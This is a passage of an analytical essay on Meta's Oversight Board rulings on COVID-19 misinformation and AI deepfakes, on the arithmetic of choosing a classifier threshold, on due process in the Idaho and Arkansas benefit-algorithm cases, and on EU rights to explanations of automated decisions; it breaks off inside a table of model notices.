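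That gap suggested that rules should differ by country. Meta all but ruled this out, saying that it lacked the capacity, that different rules would confuse users, and that errors would increase because posts and review teams cross borders.

### The COVID-19 rules under the test

On legality, the Oversight Board found that some claims on the list were much vaguer than others. Meta banned the narrow claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment and the broad claim that distancing doesn't help prevent the spread of the disease. Users had no record of when Meta added or dropped a claim. The Board left it to Meta to check whether each claim was clear enough.

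The aim was easy to accept because the treaty lists public health as a legitimate reason to restrict speech. Most of the Board's reasoning concerned whether the restriction was necessary, and it considered each less restrictive measure in turn.

Fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. Meta also barred them from rating politicians, though people in every region had told the Board that politicians were prominent sources of misinformation. The effect of demoting a post was uncertain because its position depends on what else is in each user's feed. Users also couldn't appeal against a demotion.

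Meta had tested its "neutral" labels, which it attached to both true and false posts about COVID-19. It showed one group of users the labels as usual, a second group each label once every three days, a third each label once every 30 days, and a fourth no labels. The amount of COVID-19 misinformation on the platform didn't differ significantly between the first group and the others. But these labels gave general information, such as that vaccines go through many safety tests, so the experiment is weak evidence about a label that calls a particular video fake.

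A warning screen that users must click through seems to do more. Over 90 days in late 2022, only 10% of Facebook users uncovered posts that fact-checkers had rated false or altered, although 43% of Instagram users did. The Board reported these figures but didn't consider screens as a separate option. Screens were worth considering because they can keep most Facebook users from seeing a post without removing it.

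The Board concluded that removal was proportionate while the World Health Organization (WHO) still classed COVID-19 as a global emergency. Its members had reacted differently to Meta's refusal to vary the rules by country, and they agreed on what they called a "careful compromise" that might not match each member's own view. The Board didn't set out the competing positions, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to a different conclusion.

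In its 18 recommendations, the Board asked Meta to keep removing the claims but to review all 80 regularly, for example every three or six months. It asked Meta to include dissenting scientists and experts on free expression in the reviews, and to let the public challenge a claim's place on the list. It also wanted Meta to define "false" by the best evidence available at the last review, report government requests for removal, and plan for the end of the global emergency.

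The WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. In its response on 16 June, Meta promised "a more tailored approach", according to an update to Clegg. It stopped applying the rules worldwide and kept them in countries that still had their own emergency declarations. This was a form of the country-by-country enforcement that Meta had told the Board was infeasible. The Board had based its compromise on that claim, which it could not test.

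### Labelling or removing AI videos

The choice of remedy for an AI-generated video depends largely on how the video does harm. A label can help when the harm comes from people believing the video is real, but it does little when the video would hurt someone even if every viewer knew it was fake.

In June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems didn't send it to a reviewer. Fact-checkers had it in their queue but never rated it, although the news agency AFP had found that a very similar video was AI-generated.

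Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) confirms that the company found no breach of its misinformation rules. Meta told the Board that the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent physical harm and that no outside partner had flagged it. The video had not received a label either. Meta could automatically detect AI only in still images, so a video got the ordinary "AI Info" label only if the user disclosed the use of AI or staff intervened. Only Meta's policy teams could apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label. They first looked at the video after the Board took the case, and decided it was then too late for a label to matter.

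In March 2026, the Oversight Board agreed that Meta didn't have to remove the video, because violence was unlikely to follow, but ruled that Meta should have given it the "High Risk AI" label. Some members thought a label too weak and wanted Meta to also demote such videos during wars, because people need credible information to hold governments to account. The video was already gone by the time of the ruling, because the Board's questions about the page had led Meta to investigate, disable three accounts and remove everything the page had posted.

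The Board's reasoning doesn't show what justifies the label if preventing deception isn't a legitimate aim by itself and this deception was unlikely to cause physical harm. The best justification is probably that a label hardly restricts speech, because it adds information and leaves the post where it is. Demotion does restrict speech, so the members who wanted it needed an aim from the treaty's list. The public's right to receive information is a plausible candidate.

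Two cases decided on 17 September 2026 involved real women. In one, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The councillor and another person reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it.

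Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* says the company left the video up because its protection against "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't cover adult public figures, and because it took the words to be about some refugees, not all or most of them. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally* adds that no trusted partner had flagged the video and that it didn't seem to interfere with voting.

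A majority of the Board ordered the video's removal under the hate speech rules because it accused refugees, as a group, of sexual crimes. A minority thought its real target was the councillor's supposed opinions, and political speech deserves more protection. The members also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most favoured the "High Risk AI" label, some preferred the milder "AI Info" label, and others wanted removal, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

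The second video was an altered television interview with a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better education about menstrual health. It showed her announcing an official health post, exercising absurdly and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its rule on manipulated imagery didn't cover invented conduct. Some of the material mocking her had tens of millions of views, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video for bullying.

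The table compares these cases with the Oversight Board's 2024 ruling on fake sexual images of two public figures, described in *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* (2024).

| AI-generated content | Main harm | What a label could do | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction in Haifa | Viewers believe it is war footage | Correct the belief, if it appears in time | Label |
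| Scottish councillor | Viewers believe she said it, and the words attack refugees | Correct the belief about her, but leave the attack on refugees | Remove |
| Health campaigner | Ridicule and harassment | Very little | Remove |
| Sexual images of public figures | People share and view them without consent | Nothing | Remove |

This pattern makes sense, and explains why the Board split over the councillor's case. Members who saw the video mainly as a lie about her had reason to prefer a label, while those who saw it as an attack on refugees had reason to remove it.

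Meta said it would comply with both September rulings within seven days, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes*. In 12 recommendations, the Board also proposed that Meta apply more "High Risk AI" labels, demote the posts that carry them, add warning screens to some AI content, and protect private individuals against deepfakes that invent their words or actions. Meta has 60 days to respond.

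### Choosing a threshold

Even if everyone agreed on how to treat each video, Meta would still have to find such videos among all the others, which means choosing a threshold for its classifier. The invented figures below show what happens to 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules, under a loose threshold and a strict one. The loose threshold removes posts on weaker evidence.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
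|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 31% | 75% |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 3,000 more violations and wrongly removes 17,820 more permitted posts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Let *M* be the average harm from a missed violation and *W* the average harm from a wrongful removal. The total harm is then

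Loose: 1,000*M* + 19,800*W*

Strict: 4,000*M* + 1,980*W*

The loose setting does less harm only if 3,000*M* is greater than 17,820*W*, so *M* must be more than about 5.9 times *W*. Two people could therefore agree about the rule, the classifier and every post in the batch but still disagree about the setting. Someone who thinks a missed violation is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal should choose the loose setting, while someone who thinks it is three times as bad should choose the strict one.

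The strict setting makes 5,980 mistakes and the loose one 20,800. Choosing the setting with fewer mistakes is still a value judgement, because it treats wrongly removing a post and missing a harmful one as equally bad. That is an odd judgement if, for example, the missed posts tell people to drink bleach.

The answer also changes with the number of violations. Suppose that a crisis doubles them to 20,000 in a million posts and the classifier performs as before. The loose setting catches 6,000 more violations than the strict one but wrongly removes 17,640 more posts, so it is justified once *M* is about 2.9 times *W*. A company could therefore loosen its threshold in an emergency and tighten it afterwards without changing its values. This gives some support to the Board's view that the pandemic justified exceptional removals for a limited time. In the Haifa case, by contrast, Meta activated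 its crisis protocol but kept its existing models and thresholds.

Labels also change the calculation. The classifier can't separate well the 3,000 violations and 17,820 permitted posts that fall between the two settings. Suppose that a label halves the harm of a violation, and that wrongly labelling a permitted post does a tenth of the harm of removing it. Leaving all these posts alone does the least harm if *M* is less than about 1.2 times *W*, removing them does the least if *M* is more than about 10.7 times *W*, and labelling them does the least in between. The requirement to use the least intrusive measure therefore matters most for posts that the classifier can't separate well.

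### Why rulings on single posts don't settle the ratio

A trade-off between these errors arises only when a machine has to treat many posts alike because it can't tell them apart. A body that rules on a single post doesn't face it. Before ruling on the councillor's video, the Board examined the words, the context and the signs of fabrication. A majority decided that the video broke the rules, and removing it carried no risk of removing some other, permitted post.

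Meta can also obey the ruling with either a loose or a strict threshold. It has to remove the video and, where technically possible, identical copies in the same context. A loose threshold might catch more videos of this kind than a strict one, but also more satire. The ruling doesn't establish which is better. Rulings against wrongful removals have the same limitation. A hundred rulings of each kind would show that Meta makes both mistakes, but not how many of one it should accept to avoid the other.

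The COVID-19 opinion gave the Board a better opportunity, because it concerned a whole policy. People from several regions urged the Board to prefer mistakes that protected lives, in effect treating *M* as much larger than *W*. But the Board didn't have the figures to compare the two errors. Meta had removed 27 million pieces of content between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million (4.8%) after appeals. It hadn't reviewed every appeal, and many users never appeal, so the share of wrongful removals may have been considerably higher.

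The Board knew even less about missed violations. Meta had no overall estimate of how common COVID-19 misinformation was. It estimated that posts about COVID-19 made up 1–2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States during three weeks in March 2022, and that about 0.1% of those views were of content that broke its rules on harmful misinformation. That comes to one or two in every 100,000 views of Facebook posts. Meta was removing such content at the time, so the estimate doesn't show how common it would have been otherwise.

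### Who fears which mistake

Many of the arguments over the COVID-19 rules can be read as arguments about *M* and *W*. Will Duffield, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought Meta was underrating *W*. In *Meta's Emergency* (2022), he warned that emergency rules could become permanent, encourage "censorship creep" and make Meta share responsibility for the authorities' mistakes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also responded to the Board's consultation, in *Request for Comment on PAO 2022-01 regarding Meta's COVID-19 misinformation policies* (2022). The Board summarised the ACLU's concern as the difficulty of separating fact from fiction, and opinion from assertion, across so many posts.

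Meta's record partly supports these critics. Meta had to change its position on at least two claims it had been removing, one about the virus's origins and one about its death rate. It also asked a health authority about the claim that vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was no evidence for it, but noted reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. A classifier could easily confuse a false post about heart attacks with a true one about myocarditis. If the true post is removed, readers don't know what they have missed, so wrongful removals attract less attention than false posts that stay up.

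On the other side, members of Congress led by Adam Schiff and Lori Trahan urged the Board to keep or strengthen the rules. In a letter published by Vote Smart, they warned that weakening the rules would have immense consequences for public health. The Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia argued that if Meta insisted on one global rule, it should keep removing harmful claims, because access to reliable information varied between countries. People with weak immune systems were among those at greatest risk. Someone who believed a false post could infect them even if they never saw it, and they would have no removal decision to appeal.

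They were also poorly represented in the written consultation. Of 181 public comments, 164 came from Europe, the United States and Canada, and none from sub-Saharan Africa or the Middle East and North Africa. The Board partly made up for this by holding discussions in several regions, including Africa.

The dispute over AI videos has so far mostly been about too little moderation. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, said after the Haifa ruling that the same failures were continuing in the region's current conflict. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, wants Meta to label any video that poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. Meta's current rule requires a "particularly high risk".

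The case for broader labelling is strong, because a mistaken label harms the speaker much less than a mistaken removal. Whether to remove a post should depend on the claim it makes. The argument against removal is stronger for claims about whether distancing works, since the evidence was still developing and people needed to debate the policy. Claims about bleach are different, and there the argument for removal is stronger, because an error could kill someone and the banned posts contribute almost nothing to debate. Meta's list of 80 claims included both broad and narrow ones, so a single ratio for the whole list would be hard to defend.

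### The figures a body would need

To judge a threshold, a body needs to know how many violations and how many permitted posts the system would remove at several settings, not just the current one. The precision figures that Meta publishes aren't enough for this. In the example above, the body couldn't work out from a precision of 75% how many of the 4,000 missed violations a looser setting would catch.

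To get these figures, reviewers must check posts that the system left up as well as those it removed. A simple random sample works badly when violations are rare. At the rate Meta estimated for March 2022, a sample of 100,000 views would include only one or two violations. Reviewers can instead sample more of the posts whose scores show that the classifier is unsure, then adjust the totals to correct for the oversampling. They should also record where they disagree, because disputed posts make any error rate less certain.

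The body needs the results by language and type of claim, since a classifier that works well in English and badly in other languages can still have a good average. It also needs to know how many people typically see a violation before Meta acts, and how much difference labels, demotion and warning screens make. During the COVID-19 review, Meta answered 40 of the Board's 50 questions in full. The ten it answered only in part included questions about regional and language data, the effectiveness of different measures, and how Meta had weighed competing considerations.

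With this information, a mixed body could debate a range for the ratio, publish its reasons and ask Meta to choose a setting within that range. Members wouldn't have to agree on an exact number. If each thought a missed violation was somewhere between eight and twenty times as bad as a wrongful removal, the loose setting in the example would satisfy them all.

Some people will object to weighing free expression against physical safety. They believe that removing a permitted post wrongs the speaker, and that protecting other people doesn't cancel that wrong. The body could respect this view by capping wrongful removals before it considers the ratio. A cap of one permitted post in 100 would rule out the loose setting, which removes one in 50, however harmful the missed violations were. The cap would still be a value choice, because lowering it leaves more violations online.

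## What is owed to a person when a machine has decided against them?

Wherever a body sets a threshold, some decisions will be wrong, and the people they hurt need to know why they lost and how to object. American courts worked out in cases about welfare payments what governments owe such people, decades before any agency used AI. European legislators have written specific rights on automated decisions into law.

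### A hearing before or after the cut

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. A benefit counts as property once the law entitles someone to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court heard a case against New York officials who had stopped people's welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the hearing must come first, because people with no other income might have nothing to live on while they waited.

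The agency also had to give timely notice with detailed reasons. Recipients could present evidence in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the state didn't have to supply one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. They also had to state the reasons for the ruling and the evidence it relied on.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing. He could have a hearing later and would receive full back pay if he won. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and the Court thought that doctors' reports, the main evidence in such cases, were well suited to a decision on paper.

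Under the ruling, courts decide how much procedure a situation requires by weighing the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost and work of an extra safeguard. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to cause a wrongful loss, and how much the extra safeguard would reduce that risk.

### The balance in a home-care case

Suppose a formula cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 28. She has more to lose than Eldridge did, because back pay can replace a missed cheque but not a missed meal or bath. In June 2020, for example, Arkansas withdrew a 2019 decision against Ginger Elder and gave her about 30 hours of care a week. The plaintiffs argued that this didn't compensate her for the care and treatment she had gone without, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021).

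The risk of error depends partly on what the woman can find out. If the letter gives only her new number of hours, she can't tell whether the assessor misheard an answer, the program misread it or the state changed its formula. The state can give everyone reasons at little cost, but giving everyone a hearing is expensive. The table uses invented figures for a state that cuts care for 1,000 people, 120 of them wrongly.

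| Safeguard | Total cost | Wrongful cuts prevented or reversed | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in every letter | $20,000 | 40 | $500 |
| Testing the formula before use | $50,000 | 80 | $625 |
| A hearing for everyone | $800,000 | 100 | $8,000 |

This arithmetic follows the logic of the balance, though judges don't do it. Giving reasons and testing the system are clearly worth the cost when the alternative is that someone goes weeks without enough help to eat or wash. A hearing for everyone might be worth it too, though a state can save most of the money by holding hearings only for people who ask. Testing is especially worthwhile for an automated system because one fault can affect hundreds of people.

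The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the balance in 1976 for treating procedure mainly as a way to avoid mistakes. People also want an explanation and a hearing as a sign of respect, even if the result would have been the same. This criticism matters more as models become more accurate. If a formula were right 99% of the time, a court applying the balance would have less reason to require a hearing, but the woman who lost 12 hours of care would still want someone to answer her.

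### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor visits each person and records how much help they need with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. A program then calculates the most the state will spend on them that year, starting from a constant and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer:

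Budget = constant + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

One woman's constant for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the constant, the factors and their weights in its budget formula, and many people's budgets fell. The state's letters gave the new amount without explaining the reduction, according to a case summary by Midpage. ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged cuts of as much as 42%. Sixteen people eventually represented about 3,600 in the lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

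According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the plaintiffs' lawyers found that the formula's developers had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 but could use only 733. The developers immediately threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody or lacked assessment data, and one listed a budget of $24 million. One region had too few usable records, so the model gave that region's residents less influence than their numbers warranted.

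Idaho's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10–15% of people too little money. The state had never checked how many budgets were inadequate, and it didn't recalculate the formula each year, although it knew it should. Staff used to reconsider budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. Human review was therefore correcting many budgets before the state abolished it. The 62% isn't the formula's error rate, because people with good grounds for complaint were probably more likely to ask for a review.

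The appeal that remained was hard to win. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the agency had defined that phrase, and people who lost at this stage weren't told why. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change a budget. Preparing an appeal took many hours, and the state didn't pay anyone specifically to help. Yet 859 participants had no legal guardian and didn't live with a close relative.

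Recipients also couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence. Its publisher feared that people would copy it, reducing sales, and learn which answers to give. Judge Lynn Winmill applied the *Mathews* balance and found that these concerns didn't outweigh the risk of error. An assessor had to copy scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill suggested protecting the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages and restricting their use.

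Winmill held that the formula's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans to improve and regularly test the formula, let people challenge the booklet's scores, define "health and safety", and find a competent helper for each person before confirming a reduction. He also rejected the state's third attempt at a notice, which let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" that someone needed less help, without explaining how. Someone whose budget fell because of a relative's remark would not have known what to dispute.

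The remedy has taken far longer than 90 days. Idaho agreed in 2016 to develop a new system, but the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state had still not introduced a fair one when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The court's earlier order against cuts had at least restored people's budgets while the case continued.

### Arkansas and the missing rule

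In Arkansas, nurses had long decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From January 2016, a nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports the state's finding that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours by May 2016. Some others gained hours, but the state supplied no figures on the size of the gains or losses.

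Senior officials testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in their department who could. The state had lost the data it used to set each group's hours. When the inventor of the grouping system worked out one client's result for a federal trial, it differed from the result the state's software had given. According to The Markup (2020), the lawsuits also revealed that the software vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced hundreds of people's hours.

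In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state had given Ethel Jacobs inadequate notice, but rejected her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards. The two questions are separate because a formula can be definite and still leave someone unable to tell why she lost her hours. The judge issued a permanent injunction requiring the state to give Jacobs proper notice, but the case didn't stop the state from using the algorithm for others.

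Seven other people sued in state court in January 2017, and a judge temporarily barred the state from cutting their hours. The plaintiffs alleged an average reduction of 43%, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* notes. They described harms including going without food and staying in soiled clothing, according to Midpage. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the temporary order that November.

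The plaintiffs eventually won because the state had not told the public about the algorithm when it proposed the new programme. In May 2018 the judge barred all use of the algorithm until the state adopted it properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The state then adopted the same method through an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned his finding 5 to 2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

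The ruling on public notice therefore did little to stop the state from using the formula again. The Idaho plaintiffs won a broader remedy because the judge examined the reliability of Idaho's formula as well as the state's letters. Arkansas replaced its algorithm after 2018, but *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the litigators' account, reports that the new system found 30% of people ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal.

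Returning to nurses' judgement wasn't a simple solution either. The federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The agency had a point, because two nurses might give the same person different hours. A formula can avoid that inconsistency, but if it scores cerebral palsy wrongly, the error will affect everyone with the condition.

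### When writing code makes a rule

The Arkansas dispute fits legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Under American law, an agency generally publishes a proposal and takes comments when it makes a rule for everyone, but gives a person notice and a chance to be heard when it applies the rule to them.

Citron argued that automation combines making a rule with applying it to individuals. A programmer who turns a policy into code has to settle questions that the policy leaves open, and may change the policy by mistake. The program then automatically applies the programmer's version to each person. The public never comments on the real rule because it exists only in the code, and a person at a hearing can't easily challenge a rule that nobody there can see. In one of Citron's examples, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public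 benefits system.

In Arkansas, the way a vendor's software handled cerebral palsy had the same effect as a rule giving people with that condition less care. No official had proposed such a rule, and people learned what the software was doing only through a lawsuit.

Human caseworkers also bend rules, and they rarely publish what they do. But a caseworker who misunderstands a policy usually affects only her own clients, and a colleague may notice that she decides differently. Software applies the same misunderstanding to everyone, so there may be no odd result to notice.

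Citron's argument needs some adjustment for statistical models, because their weights come from data and not from a programmer translating a written policy. But the problem is at least as serious, because when Idaho's developers fitted their formula to 733 records, they in effect wrote a rule about how much each disability was worth. Citron's remedies included testing systems, keeping records that show how the software reached each result, and creating review boards through which the public could comment on a system's design. An oversight body could invite such comment by publishing the formula and worked examples before the operator starts using it.

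### European rights to an explanation and a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

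In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score estimating whether a customer would repay, and the bank refused the loan. The word "solely" in Article 22 had seemed to give organisations an easy way to avoid it, because SCHUFA could say that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

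The same reasoning could bring a company that sells risk scores to health insurers under Article 22 if the insurers' staff almost always follow the scores, even though the insurer issues the decision. The Court didn't say how often staff must depart from a score before it stops being decisive. An oversight body could help by publishing how often staff depart from the scores.

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this entitles them to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used and of how their own data led to the result. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person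 how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The attachments to the Idaho notices listed the answers and the dollar amounts but didn't explain why a budget had fallen. A statement such as "You would have kept 40 hours if the assessor had recorded that you need extensive help getting out of bed" goes further, and is more useful to most people than 16 pages setting out the algorithm. Their lawyers will still want the algorithm, because such a statement assumes that the formula is right.

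### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

In content moderation, hosting services owe users a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA when they remove or demote a post, stop payments for it, or suspend or close an account. They must send it by the time the restriction takes effect if they have the user's contact details. Each statement must give the following information:

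- what the service did, and for how long and in which countries if that is relevant
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report
- whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision
- the law or term of service it applied, and why the content broke it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. Platforms must answer in a timely manner, but the article sets no deadline. Users who lose can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body or to court.

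The DSA doesn't require a hearing before a platform acts. For a single post this is usually a reasonable compromise, because speed matters and the platform can put the post back. It is harder to accept when a business loses its account, and with it most of its customers, for several weeks.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and health services, and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, but not systems that moderate content.

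Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong), override an output and stop the system. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide for it.

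These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so people would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

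| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automation | Human intervention and a chance to contest, with some exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Same decisions, on request | An intelligible explanation | Since May 2018 |
| DSA, Article 17 | A host restricts content or an account | Reasons, including any use of automation | Since August 2023 for the first very large platforms, February 2024 for others |
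| DSA, Article 20 | A platform restricts content or rejects a report | A free complaint that staff supervise | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | A person able to override the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions using a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements | Not safe to rely on before December 2027 |

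The postponement leaves a gap when an official cuts someone's benefits after seriously considering an AI's recommendation. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because the official made a real decision, and Article 86 may not apply yet. National administrative law may still require the official to give reasons, but those reasons might not mention the AI.

### Why the Constitution doesn't bind Meta

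American due process cases give users no claim against a platform. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, and courts apply it to private organisations only in limited circumstances, such as when an organisation performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that hosting other people's speech isn't such a function. Meta can therefore close an account without the hearing that New York owed a welfare recipient, even if the owner depends on the account for a living.

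The same limit protects private health insurers. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), the Court ruled that insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for injured workers' treatment until a reviewer had checked whether it was necessary. Pennsylvania law allowed them to withhold payment but left the decision to the insurers. By contrast, a state agency that buys an algorithm from a private company keeps its duties, because the agency still cuts the benefits.

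Legislators could impose similar duties by statute, as the EU has. Texas and Florida passed laws requiring large platforms to explain removals to users. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas requirement, and another found that Florida's was probably too burdensome to be constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether such requirements are constitutional.

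### The Instagram ban

In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ruled for the first time on the permanent closure of an account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew, and then disabled the account because of the danger to her. Three other posts included a sexual insult to the journalist and a homophobic slur against politicians.

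The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta handles bans in general. Meta usually adds a "strike" to an account for each violation and disables the account when it reaches a certain number, though it can disable an account immediately for a severe enough violation. This account was close to the strike limit, and Meta had restricted it ten times in a year, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Instagram, unlike Facebook, doesn't suspend repeat offenders for increasing periods, so its reviewers had no option between these mild restrictions and a permanent ban. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating factors.

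In more than 750 public comments on account bans, many users said they had never learned what they had done or had no working way to appeal. Others believed that a machine had decided their appeal too. Many reported bans for child sexual exploitation although they had posted nothing of the kind. One user told reporters that Meta had accused her of this without identifying any post, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). These comments can't show how often Meta is wrong, but a notice that doesn't identify the offending post is inadequate even if the ban is correct.

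The Board asked Meta and other platforms to publish clear rules on permanent bans and to give detailed reasons for each ban, including any part that automation or a government request played. It also asked them to let users explain in writing why they are appealing, to give borderline cases priority for human review, and to provide regular figures on bans.

The Board also wants companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This could protect someone whom an abuser pursues across several platforms, as this journalist said happened to her. But an innocent person could lose their accounts on other platforms because of one company's mistake, so any such programme would need a way to send corrections to every company that received the warning.

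The Board also treated the journalist as someone to whom Meta owed due process. Meta's delay had left her in danger and deprived the account holder of earlier warnings that might have changed his behaviour. The same safeguard, prompt review by a competent person, would have helped both the speaker and his target.

The ruling had two procedural weaknesses. Meta had referred the case, so the Board heard from the journalist but received no statement from the man whose account Meta had closed. The Board's rules also still don't let it hear appeals from banned users. Even if they did, the Board would be too slow for most of them, since this case took from 20 January to 4 June, according to the Oversight Board.

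### A model notice and timetable

The notices below combine the safeguards from these cases and statutes. In the invented health example, a formula cuts a woman's home care. In the speech example, a boxing coach posts a photo of his next opponent with the words "Tomorrow I finish you", and a classifier labels the post a threat.

| | Home care | Instagram account |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "We plan to reduce your care from 40 hours a week to 28 on 15 June." | "We have hidden one post and paused your account. You can't post for now." |
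| Rule applied | "Our home-care rules set hours by care group. You have moved from group 9 to group 6." | "We remove threats of serious violence. Sporting talk is allowed." |
| Decisive data | "On 3 April the nurse recorded that you need limited help getting out of bed. Last year she recorded extensive help. With last year's answer, you would keep 40 hours." | "Your post of 31 May, shown here, with the words 'Tomorrow I finish you'. No earlier strikes counted." |
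| AI's role | "A formula chose your group and hours. A member of staff checked the answers against the nurse's notes." | "A classifier flagged the post and paused the account. Nobody had reviewed it when we sent this." |
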